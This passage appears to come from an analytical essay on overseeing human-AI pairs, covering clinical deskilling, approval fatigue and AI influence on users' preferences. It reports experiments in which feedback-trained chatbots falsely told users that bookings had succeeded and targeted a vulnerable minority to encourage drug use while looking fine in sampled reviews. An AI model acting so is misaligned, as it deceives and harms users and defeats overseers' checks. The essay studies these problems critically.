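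Physicians who used the AI in this trial averaged 1.8 exchanges with it. That is closer to consulting a reference book than to the continuous back-and-forth of an augmented agent. Much of the evidence on "human-AI teams" comes from similarly brief encounters, so it is weak evidence about a doctor who has worked with the same system every day for a year.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports another trial, in which 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could reconsider. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI's advice led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones.

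In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these (65%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought the AI's sources didn't support its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought the sources did.

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random. A physician who already found the answer persuasive may have read its sources more generously. Still, judging an answer by its sources is reasonable, because the AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters saw support and 65.8% of those where they did not. But this habit does not catch errors that come with plausible evidence.

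Explanations have a similar double effect. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 studies, found that they raise clinicians' trust in an AI even when its advice is wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which a systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *AutoAnalysis*, by contrast, found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. These findings are compatible if explanations make people accept more of the AI's advice, right or wrong. Average accuracy then rises as long as the AI is usually right, but more of its errors get through.

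### Does working with AI erode skill?

All these experiments end within hours, so they cannot show how years of working with AI affect a person's own ability. The most discussed field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera while AI tools can mark possible polyps on the screen. A standard quality measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

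In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such a tool. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, they compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the tool was introduced. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). If the patients were comparable, the doctors found no adenoma in about six of every hundred patients in whom they would previously have found one.

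The main criticism is that the patients in the two periods may not have been comparable. They were not randomly assigned, and the review notes that a seasonal pattern, a longer trend or a change in the mix of patients could account for some of the fall. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for differences they could measure, but this adjustment cannot rule out the effect of differences they did not measure. The review's search for direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians found only this study.

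*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, found no such decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after it was removed. The study measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For less experienced doctors, it was 31.9% before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its initial rate.

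The two studies do not directly contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. Even if it does, doctors who use AI most days may still perform worse on the days they have to work without it.

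Other explanations are possible. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, which makes their results unreliable. Of the 13 doctors, six found polyps less often at the end than at the start, and five found them more often.

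Pedersen and colleagues cite two other studies. In one, doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the AI was on, which suggests how a habit of searching might weaken. In the other, unaided detection did not decline in the three years after a hospital introduced AI, although the experience doctors normally gain over that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

### Programmers and approval fatigue

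Software developers now spend much of their time supervising agents, which regularly stop to ask for permission. Mitchell and colleagues call the habit of approving these requests without much attention "approval fatigue". They cite developers' accounts, including a complaint that the process makes the loop "stultifying".

They also cite research on the shortcuts that experienced developers take. Some treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and some assume that code is correct if it passes its automated tests, even though tests cover only the failures that somebody thought of. Developers also become distant from code they did not write, and then struggle to find and fix simple problems in it. Even experts rely on agents too much when they step slightly outside their field, for instance when they work in an unfamiliar programming language.

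This is good evidence that approval fatigue exists and that people find it unpleasant, but it doesn't measure how many harmful requests people approve. Mitchell and colleagues give no approval rates, and a high rate would prove little by itself, since if an agent's requests are mostly sensible, most of them should be approved. A better measure would be the share of harmful requests that people approve, and how that share changes between the first request of the day and the fortieth.

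### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues' claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" builds on a much older idea. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automating a job leaves the human operator to handle whatever the machine cannot, but takes away the practice they need to do so. As automation improves, emergencies become rarer and harder, and the operator becomes less ready to take over.

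Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents. Besides the loss of practice, they point out that watching an agent is more passive than doing the job, so the overseer's grasp of the situation weakens too. Newcomers may be even worse off, since they may never acquire the skill. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. It suggests the lawyer may eventually lose the feel for what a contract has left out.

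Some steps of this argument have better support than others. There is evidence that people watching a reliable machine miss things. The same article mentions flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when the automation failed or misled them, although they had the information they needed to notice the problem. This shows a momentary lapse of attention rather than a decline in ability over time. The colonoscopy studies measure ability over time, but their results conflict.

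Weaker unaided skill may make people worse at supervising AI, but this is an inference, and it is more plausible for some types of error than others. If an AI marks a harmless fold of tissue as a polyp, the doctor only has to look at what it marked, but if it misses a polyp, nothing on the screen shows her where to look, and she has to find it much as she would without AI. A loss of unaided skill should therefore matter most when the AI misses something. The same applies to a radiologist whose AI leaves a bleed unmarked.

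Critics of the argument say that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for its user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to keep up with. This is a good reason to doubt the comparison. They also cite early brain-imaging evidence of weaker connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. This is less convincing, because a difference in brain activity during an essay does not show that anyone has become worse at spotting mistakes.

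People might also learn from working with AI. Pedersen and colleagues expected the Norwegian doctors to keep finding more polyps after the tool was gone, because they would have learned from what it flagged. They found no significant lasting gain and no lasting loss.

None of these studies tracked what share of the AI's errors a group of overseers caught over a period of months. Such a study would need known errors, a comparison group that worked without AI, and enough time for habits to form. The overseers and researchers would also have to keep agreeing on what counts as an error, which they may not if working with the AI has changed the overseers' standards.

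## Whose standards count when AI changes the person?

Supervising something requires comparing it with a standard. When people use AI for their own purposes, the standard is usually what they want or approve of. For instance, a writer decides whether a draft is good, and the user of a coding agent decides whether its plan is acceptable. But working with an AI can change what people want. If the writer gradually comes to like the AI's style, she will approve more of its drafts even if they haven't changed. She has little reason to suspect anything, because the drafts are good by her present standard.

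Someone whose standards have changed after using AI can look at all the evidence and see no mistake. This differs from cognitive surrender, where people who adopt a chatbot's wrong answer to a puzzle still want the right one and will usually admit the mistake when they see it.

Bryant argues that people's criteria for judging their own performance are rarely fixed and depend on their goals, values, beliefs and feelings in a given situation. He describes how software adapts an internet search as it proceeds and steers the person's preferences and goals. As these shift, so do their criteria for judging whether the search went well. He does not measure how often this happens.

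### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related effects in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions are out of line with their values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

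Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might lead this person to believe the forest is degraded scrubland. It might instead leave their beliefs intact but pressure them into ranking economic needs above the environment. Or it might draft a public comment for them that misstates a position they still hold.

By this definition, losing a skill is not always disempowering. People who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS are not disempowered. A radiologist who can no longer find small bleeds unaided is disempowered only if this leaves her with false beliefs about her patients or stops her from acting on her values.

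The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone's authentic values were, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a visit to the doctor, who controls the patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. That control creates the potential for disempowerment, but a good doctor does not disempower the patient. The potential counted as severe if, for example, the AI confirmed a user's delusion or the user systematically handed moral judgements over to it.

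Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common kind, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. These figures are approximate because a language model did the grading. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose test because the scale has only four levels, from none to severe.

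The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that the AI drafted and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgements in this sample, but they warn that their method could easily miss it, because it relies largely on users recognising within the same conversation that a judgement was not really theirs. Someone whose values have changed completely will feel no regret, so the method is weakest when the user's own standards have changed.

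Users' ratings are not a reliable warning either. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were still above average when there were signs that users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when there were signs of distorted value judgements or actions, probably because those signs often included regret. So people seem to mark the AI down only after they realise something has gone wrong. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply, though, and some may like being told what to do.

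In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from around June 2025. The cause is unknown. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual. Conversations about personal matters became more common, but the rate also rose among those conversations. People may have become more willing to confide in the AI. Or fewer people may have left ratings to complain about basic mistakes as the models made fewer of them, which would have increased the share of personal conversations in the sample.

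Sharma and colleagues also expect that people will have to compete with human-AI teams before fully autonomous AI. If these teams are more efficient but their work expresses human values less faithfully, important economic and cultural work could drift away from those values, even though a person took part in all of it. This is a forecast, but the researchers cite an experiment in which people wrote with an opinionated language model and the opinions in their texts shifted, a change that an employer who measured only speed and quality would not notice.

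### A model of preferences that an AI can influence

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. Researchers usually model an AI's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI looks for a policy, a way of choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward. The reward function represents what a person wants, and it stays fixed.

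Carroll and colleagues let it change. They add a variable, *θ*, for the person's cognitive state, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person evaluates things. The rule for what happens next becomes

*T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*),

the probability that action *a*, taken in state *s* with a person in cognitive state *θ*, leads to state *s*′ and cognitive state *θ*′. The AI's action therefore affects both the world and the person who will judge it. Each *θ* has its own reward function, so the same step can be good by one and bad by another.

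Under one definition, an AI influences someone if the person's reward function is likely to develop differently than it would if the AI did nothing. Applying this definition requires knowing what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, which can be hard to establish when the person and the AI have worked together every day for a year.

Suppose a writer can write rough drafts in her own voice (A) or smooth drafts in the AI's voice (B). She values A at 10 and B at 6. If the AI leaves her taste alone, she continues with A. If it influences her taste, she comes to value A at 4 and B at 12, and switches to B. Should the AI influence her taste?

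The AI should not influence her if we judge by her initial standard, because she would get B, which she values at 6, instead of A, which she values at 10. It should if we judge by her satisfaction at the end, because she would then value B at 12, more than the 10 she would have got from A. Asking her afterwards doesn't settle the matter, because she will be glad of the outcome either way. If the AI has left her alone, she prefers A by 10 to 6, and if it has influenced her, she prefers B by 12 to 4.

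Another possible standard is how she values her work at each moment. Suppose that under the AI's influence she switches to B at once but keeps her old taste for the first month. Over six months, her work is then worth 6 + (5 × 12) = 66, compared with 60 if the AI leaves her alone. Over two months, it is worth 18 with the AI's influence and 20 without it. The totals are equal at three months, and the total with influence is higher from four months onward.

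| Whose standard | Average monthly value if left alone | Average monthly value if influenced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial self | 10 | 6 | Leave her alone |
| Self at each moment | 10 | 11 | Influence her |
| Final self | 10 | 12 | Influence her |
| Self after reflection | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on what she would conclude |

These comparisons assume that a 12 from the influenced writer means more satisfaction than a 10 from the original one. But her scores would also rise if the AI had merely made her easier to please.

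### Four standards and their flaws

Judging an AI's influence by the standards a person started with can trap them, even though it seems like the safest choice. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, whom an AI could turn into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob starts out with ordinary views, his initial standards protect him. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, following those standards means keeping him one, and drawing him back if he begins to change his mind.

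The initial standard can even favour changing the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he is miserable.

Judging by the self at each moment ignores nobody's present experience. Carroll and colleagues argue that many recommender systems do roughly this when they maximise clicks over time. But as the writer's case shows, this standard can favour making a person dissatisfied for a short time if they become easier to satisfy later. The researchers prove a general version of this for a simple class of cases with two cognitive states, where the person cannot return from the second to the first. If the second state offers a higher average reward in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will always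 do best by influencing the person.

Making the system plan less far ahead does not reliably solve the problem. Clickbait, for instance, gets attention immediately but loses the user's trust later, so a system that looks only a short way ahead has a stronger incentive to use it.

Judging by the final self's standards has the benefit of hindsight but gives no weight to what the person wanted earlier. Alice, another of Carroll and colleagues' characters, asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. It learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, and she ends up content with fast food. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people rate a response after reading it, so a response can score well by persuading its reader.

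In principle, most people would probably choose the self after reflection. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early proposal of this kind, which was to aim for what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer. But somebody has to work out what they would want. In the writer's case, we cannot tell from the numbers whether she would conclude, after careful thought, that her old voice was precious or merely a habit.

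*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) discusses a compromise from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, which gives some weight to past, present and future selves. In a simple version of the writer's case, suppose her initial self has weight *w* and her final self has weight 1 − *w*. Influence scores 6*w* + 12(1 − *w*) and leaving her alone scores 10, so influence wins if *w* is less than one third. The compromise takes every self into account, but the answer depends on the weights, and the writer's two selves may well disagree about those too.

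Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, and the other four try in different ways to limit influence. The most cautious allows a policy only if every self the person could become would judge it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. The writer's initial self would veto the influence, by 10 to 6. This rule prevents a lot of harm, but a single dissenting self can block an action, and in several of the researchers' examples the AI may do nothing at all. They conclude that there may be no neat solution, though they take some comfort that people often help each other acceptably without one.

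### When approval becomes training data

The choice of standard matters when developers train the AI on people's approval. Suppose a developer tries two versions of a writing assistant on many people like the writer. One leaves their taste alone and the other changes it. If people's ratings reflect their satisfaction at the end, the second version wins by 12 to 10, and the developer keeps it. The next round of ratings comes from people whose taste the assistant has already changed. The developer sees satisfaction go up and has no obvious reason to investigate.

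That is a thought experiment, but there is evidence that models can learn to exploit people's ratings during training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a chatbot to book a ticket, but its booking tool failed. The users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when they heard about it, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

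In another setting, users discussed their problems with the chatbot as if it were a therapist, and some rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to identify them from the information it had about them and to encourage their harmful behaviour, while behaving properly with everyone else. An overseer who read a random sample of conversations would therefore see almost nothing wrong.

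The obvious remedies only partly helped. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking. Adding safety data did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when it made up to three quarters of the training mix. The added data did improve the models' scores on standard safety tests, which could give developers false confidence.

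The users in these experiments were language models, some of which the researchers deliberately made easy to exploit, and the trained models were small by today's standards. The results show what this kind of training can produce, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens in products. The trained models also didn't have to change the users' underlying standards. A traveller whom the chatbot deceives still wants a ticket, and will be angry when she gets to the airport. The writer's approval is harder to correct, because it accurately reflects what she now likes.

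Developers also don't have to train on raw approval. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a system that scores possible replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They gave it 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and had it choose among up to 32 replies to each. Its choices were about as disempowering as randomly chosen replies, so it neither shared the clear tilt in users' ratings nor corrected for it.

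Mitchell and colleagues worry that the human rater will become "the exploitable part of the reward channel". They think approvals can still be useful for training if someone audits them against an independent measure of how good the oversight was. Such an audit works for the traveller, since the developer can check whether a ticket exists. It should also work for many of a radiologist's judgements, because later scans may reveal whether a patient was bleeding. It's much less clear what to check the writer's taste against, unless someone recorded it before the AI changed it.

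### Doesn't all education change people?

One objection is that people change one another's standards all the time, often for the better. A good teacher changes what students find interesting as well as what they know. If an AI persuades a radiologist that a kind of shadow she used to ignore is dangerous, and it is right, her standards have improved. A rule that AI must never change what people value would eliminate much of the benefit of AI tutors and therapy chatbots.

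This objection is right about influence in general, and most researchers in this area accept it. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that people's values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI can go wrong by causing illegitimate changes or preventing legitimate ones. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* supports the worry about preventing legitimate change. A system that learns only from someone's past preferences gives no weight to their future self, and in the paper's experiments, people did worse overall the more strongly the AI anchored to the past.

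We cannot distinguish the two kinds of change using the numbers alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing an example's story while keeping its mathematics changes people's intuitions about it. If A is an evening on the sofa and B is an evening run, the writer's figures describe someone who learns to love exercise. Most people would welcome that influence, although every number is the same. Something the numbers leave out must therefore also matter, such as how the change came about.

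In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose several limits on an AI's influence that could serve as marks of legitimacy. One is that the AI should not increase the factual errors on which someone's preferences depend. This rules out the false booking and the confirmed delusion, and it is probably the easiest limit to defend. But it may not cover the writer, who has read many smooth drafts and may have no false beliefs.

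Another is that the person should endorse the outcome in retrospect. Kanwal and Tran judge this by the person's preferences at the end, so it has the same weakness as relying on the final self. The writer now prefers B by 12 to 4 and would endorse what happened. It might be better to ask what she thinks after careful reflection. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a practical approach in which a language model guides people through a conversation to help them work out what they value. But the model's questions may shape their answers. Kanwal and Tran cite classic experiments in which more people favoured a medical treatment when they heard how many patients survived than when they heard how many died, although the odds were the same. If the AI that changed the writer's taste also guides her reflection, her answers are weak evidence that the change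 was legitimate.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) adds that some apparent changes of mind are just inconsistency. It suggests that an AI should follow a new moral judgement if the person formed it after considering all the information, and might reasonably ignore it otherwise. This rule is sensible for a single decision but hard to apply to a taste that someone acquired over months without deciding to.

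Kanwal and Tran would also limit the size and speed of the change. At each step, they measure the distance between the person's expected preferences with the AI and those under some baseline, such as having no AI. They cap each distance and, separately, the sum of the distances. If distance means the total change in the two scores, the writer has moved 12 points, 6 on each, so a limit of 5 at any step would have protected her. The same limit would also have prevented the change in the person who learned to love running, who also moved 12 points.

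The baseline can help with this. For an educational AI, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the student with one who had a human tutor, so that the AI may change people about as much as a teacher would. But someone still has to decide what kind of tutor to use for the comparison. Kanwal and Tran also accept that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose preferences come from addiction, since leaving that person alone does not respect their agency. They leave the limits open and have not yet tested the proposal on real people.

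Self-determination, or how far people direct the change themselves, is another possible mark. Someone who signs up for a philosophy course knows that it may change her mind, chooses it partly for that reason, and can leave, whereas the writer only asked for help with her drafts. Self-determination probably explains better than the other marks why these two cases feel different, but it does not settle every case. Alice is directing her own life both when she asks her assistant to refuse her future requests for fast food and when she later asks for a burger.

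Even so, an outside overseer doesn't have to decide which of the writer's tastes is better to find out whether she knew the assistant might change her style, and whether she can still write in her old voice. It is harder to establish what she valued before she started using the assistant. If the overseer asks her after months of work with it, she might sincerely say that she had always wanted to write this way.

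## Is there a theory of the pair as a single agent?

An overseer needs some idea of how a pair works well to tell whether one is working badly. Bryant offers an account of this, but so far it is more a vocabulary than a theory that evidence could refute. Three older bodies of work, none about modern AI, supply parts it lacks: a way to tell when people and machines are losing control of a task, a limit on what a supervisor with few available responses can achieve, and a test of whether a group's judgements are consistent.

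### Convergence and divergence

Bryant starts from the mismatch described earlier, between slow, short-sighted people and fast, far-sighted machines. He doesn't consider any of these traits a fault in itself, because a narrow search is efficient for a routine problem and slowness can help someone explore an idea.

Combining them badly causes problems. In convergence, one member dominates and the other's strengths are lost. In divergence, both stay active but work in conflicting ways, so the pair is fast and slow, or detailed and crude, at the same time. In one of his examples, a clinician overrides an expert system's advice. She may become more confident in herself and less confident in the system, while the system logs her override as an error and might flag her as a risk. Because they treat the override in opposite ways, they will probably work together less well next time.

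He claims that the usual correction for people can make an AI system's problem worse, and vice versa. Schools and employers train people to search more than they naturally would, while engineers limit AI systems to stop them searching too much. In a pair, a well-trained person may keep pushing a system that already searches too much to search more. The engineers' limits are often simple rules of thumb, which can build human blind spots into the system.

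He also explains how divergence builds up. People learn mostly from feedback, after seeing how something turned out. An AI system can also adjust during the work, which he calls feedforward. In his diagram of a healthy pair, the AI rearranges a few components partway through a cycle, and the person has caught up by the end. In an unhealthy pair, the AI rearranges half of them and the person doesn't catch up. The AI makes more changes in the next cycle, and eventually the two have different pictures of every component. Something similar could happen to a project plan that an AI reorganises every hour and a manager reads on Fridays.

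### Metamodels and fit

Bryant uses "metamodel" to mean a general pattern of thinking and acting from which more specific ways of working come. He describes three and links each to a period of history. In the replicative pattern, people copy what they inherited and correct any deviation. In the adaptive pattern, they set their own goals and learn from results. In the generative pattern, which he thinks digital technology makes possible, a pair can rebuild its way of working while it works. He expects people to keep choosing the older patterns too, for instance in religious and family life.

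For him, good supervision means finding the pattern that fits the context. In his terms, a pattern underfits when it admits too much noise and variation, as when a pair rethinks its whole method for every invoice. It overfits when it shuts out too many possibilities, as when a pair handles every manuscript like an invoice. He changes the sense of both words somewhat from machine learning, where an overfitted model has learned the noise in its training data as if it were meaningful.

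He names particular kinds of mismatch with four words that share the Latin prefix *ambi*, meaning "both". They are easier to understand as situations:

- **Ambimodal** means flat and layered at once. A company installs AI that links every part of the business directly, but its staff still work through departments and managers.
- **Ambiopic** means far-sighted and near-sighted at once. A machine-learning system searches an enormous amount of data, but racial prejudice guides what it looks for.
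- **Ambiactive** means stimulating and suppressing the same thing. A self-driving car monitors dozens of variables and adjusts constantly, while its passenger follows a simple rule and reacts slowly.
- **Ambidextrous** means combining different ways of working, such as exploring new methods and exploiting familiar ones. A schoolteacher has to adopt digital tools but falls back on the methods she trained in, so she and the software obstruct each other.

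Bryant thinks a moderate amount of each can be useful when conditions are unpredictable, because a pair with more varied responses adapts more easily. He thinks only the extremes do harm, but he gives no scale for telling them from moderate amounts.

### Nine patterns of supervision

Bryant's nine arrangements of human and technological supervision are the closest he comes to a practical tool. He names a specific risk for five of them.

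| Pattern | Human | Technological | Where it belongs | Risk he names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low | Routine and traditional activities | Reinforces people's short-sightedness and bias |
| 2 | Medium | Low | Activities that people mainly direct | None |
| 3 | High | Low | Activities guided by ordinary human values | Human short-sightedness and bias distort the work |
| 4 | Low | Medium | Mechanical systems that run by themselves | None |
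| 5 | Medium | Medium | Surgery; exploratory and creative work | Too little supervision, leading to incoherence |
| 6 | High | Medium | Not discussed separately | None |
| 7 | Low | High | Highly digital systems | People's input is shut out, and they become docile and dependent |
| 8 | Medium | High | Not discussed separately | None |
| 9 | High | High | Complex, fast-changing expert work | The two kinds of supervision conflict |

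Pattern 3 risks convergence on the person, pattern 7 risks convergence on the machine, and pattern 9 risks divergence. Any of the nine can be right for some work, but it is a mistake to use one where another would fit better, such as pattern 3 for work better suited to the balance of pattern 5.

In the table, the pattern with the most supervision also has the most scope for conflict, so more supervision is not always better. But the table is least informative about some arrangements that are now common. A programmer who reads most of what a coding agent proposes, while automated tests check all of it, is probably in pattern 8. If she approves everything unread one afternoon, she has slipped into pattern 7. Bryant doesn't say how an overseer would notice the change.

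He explains that the levels are also relative. They show how much each kind of supervision matters within an arrangement, not its absolute strength, so two hospitals could both claim pattern 9 with very different amounts of checking. A later chapter of the book swaps two of the patterns, citing pattern 7 for cases where people dominate and pattern 3 for cases where machines do. If the scheme's inventor can mix them up, independent observers would need much tighter definitions to classify real pairs reliably.

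### Supervision from inside the pair

Most oversight runs in one direction, from the person to the machine. Bryant wants supervision to be joint. He doesn't set out a procedure, but his examples imply that each member of the pair should also regulate the other, and that both should adjust to make this possible.

Much of the adjusting consists of holding the AI back. He suggests slowing some of its processes to a pace people can follow, and simplifying others while people learn to handle more complexity. In a self-driving car, this could mean showing the passenger three important readings instead of thirty. Simplifying can also make the machine safer, because a car that is about to hit a pedestrian should brake without first working out the pedestrian's age.

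An AI tool could also regulate its user, though this is less familiar. Suppose a radiologist usually spends 40 seconds on a scan, but late in a shift she starts approving scans after five seconds. Her AI tool could detect this and stop showing its marks until she has looked for herself. The tool would then be supervising her, and in this case it would probably help.

Joint supervision assumes that each member can see what the other is doing, yet Bryant also argues that many of the AI's adjustments are too fast for humans to be conscious of. Slowing the AI down would help, but it would lose some of the speed that made it worth using. A pair that supervises itself can also share a blind spot. If the tool learned what counts as a normal reading from this radiologist's past work, it won't flag her habits. Joint supervision can correct one member's lapses, but it doesn't replace an outside overseer.

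Full harmony wouldn't always be ideal either. Bryant imagines a self-driving car that has complete information about its passengers' needs and makes its workings completely clear to them. He thinks this may be right for controlling a vehicle, but in creative or social work it could remove the differences that make a person's contribution valuable.

### Commitments that the pair can revise

Bryant proposes that commitments keep a pair on course while its methods keep changing. By commitments he means values, beliefs or patterns of action that someone feels bound to. He hopes they will anchor the pair in ordinary human experience.

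He adds that the pair should be able to relax, update and rebuild these commitments, and he calls commitments that allow this "generative". His example is health care that aims at overall quality of life instead of crude measures of the services delivered. Patients, clinicians and AI systems would develop the goals as they go. A patient who at first wanted to live as long as possible might come to prefer fewer treatments and more time at home.

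These two ideas are in tension, because commitments that the pair can revise may not constrain it. For example, the writer whose taste drifted towards her AI assistant's smooth style might, together with the assistant, revise their commitment from "write in her voice" to "write smoothly". An overseer who measured fit against the pair's current commitments would then record an improvement.

Bryant accepts that many traditional commitments deserve protection, and he leaves the supervision of generative commitments to a future science. A modest first step, which Bryant doesn't propose, would be to keep a dated record of the pair's commitments and of which member proposed each change. An overseer could then see that the commitments had changed, though not whether the change was good.

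### What would count against it?

Bryant himself calls his theorising "prospective", so it is fair to ask what a test would look like.

At present, the account can explain almost any result afterwards. Under this account, people who adopted a chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles formed pairs that converged on the machine, while kidney specialists who ignored GPT-5's correct diagnoses formed pairs that converged on the person, or perhaps diverged. Researchers could not have used the account to predict which would happen in either case. Likewise, the claim that pairs do well when the pattern fits explains nothing if doing well is the only sign of fit.

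The following measures are suggestions for making the account testable, and nobody has validated them for this purpose.

Researchers can measure who moves whom by recording each member's view before they confer and tracking how their disagreements end. Suppose that in 100 disagreements the person switches to the AI's answer 70 times, the AI switches to the person's 10 times, and 20 remain unresolved. A simple dominance score is (70 − 10) ÷ 100 = 0.6, where 1 means the AI always prevails and −1 means the person always does. The 20 unresolved cases are a rough measure of divergence. An AI that gave way whenever the person objected might score −0.8, which is also convergence, though people may be slower to see it as a problem. Neither number is bad in itself. If the AI was right in 68 of the 70 cases, the person was wise to switch.

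Suppose an agent makes 60 changes an hour to a shared project and the person can examine 12. After three hours, 144 changes are unexamined. Bryant's account of divergence implies that the person's understanding of the project should get worse as this backlog grows, even if the share of faulty changes stays constant. It also implies that slowing the agent should help. If people with large backlogs understood their projects as well as people with none, that would be evidence against his account.

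To test whether a pattern of supervision fits the task, researchers could randomly assign similar pairs to different patterns, give them both routine and creative tasks, and fix the criteria for success in advance. The account predicts that the best pattern will depend on the task. If one pattern worked best for every task, the idea of fit would have little use.

Even a successful test might only confirm what researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, already knew. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people and machines each do better, and Bryant's opening contrast resembles an updated version of that list. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it when it would help. Their distinction covers much of convergence, and studies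 of "automation surprises", in which pilots lose track of what the autopilot is doing and why, cover much of divergence.

Two of his claims go further. One is that the corrections compound, so training people to search more widely could improve the work they do alone but harm the work they do with an AI. The other is that a moderate mismatch works better than a perfect match or an extreme mismatch when conditions are unpredictable. Experiments could test both claims, and a clear positive result for either would be good evidence that the account adds something.

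His starting premise also needs checking against current AI. In the biology laboratory described earlier, the agent took a short cut by letting a single fly stand for the whole group, while the people went through the procedure step by step. Which member of the pair is crude and which is careful seems to depend on the task. If so, a theory should treat these traits as variables to measure in each pair instead of assuming them.

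### Joint cognitive systems

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who study safety and human-machine systems, also treat people and machines as one unit. They began this work in the early 1980s and set it out at length in *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005). They argue that researchers had focused too much on the interaction between a person and a machine, as if they were separate things exchanging messages. In their view, it matters more whether the two together can keep control of the task.

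They draw the boundary of a joint system according to purpose. Anything that matters for keeping control is inside if the system can control it and part of the environment if it can't. For a pilot and an aircraft, the flaps are inside and the weather is outside. For the radiologist and her AI, the order of the scans is inside if she can change it. The vendor's overnight software update is outside, although it may affect her work more than anything else that week. An overseer at the hospital could draw a larger boundary that includes the vendor's contract.

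This helps specify what an overseer should supervise, which Bryant's account leaves vague. Hollnagel and Woods also describe how control deteriorates. At its best, control is strategic and takes long-term goals into account. Under pressure it becomes tactical, guided by known procedures, and then opportunistic, driven by whatever stands out. At worst it is scrambled, and the next action is close to random. An overseer can look for these modes in the pair's behaviour without first deciding which member is responsible.

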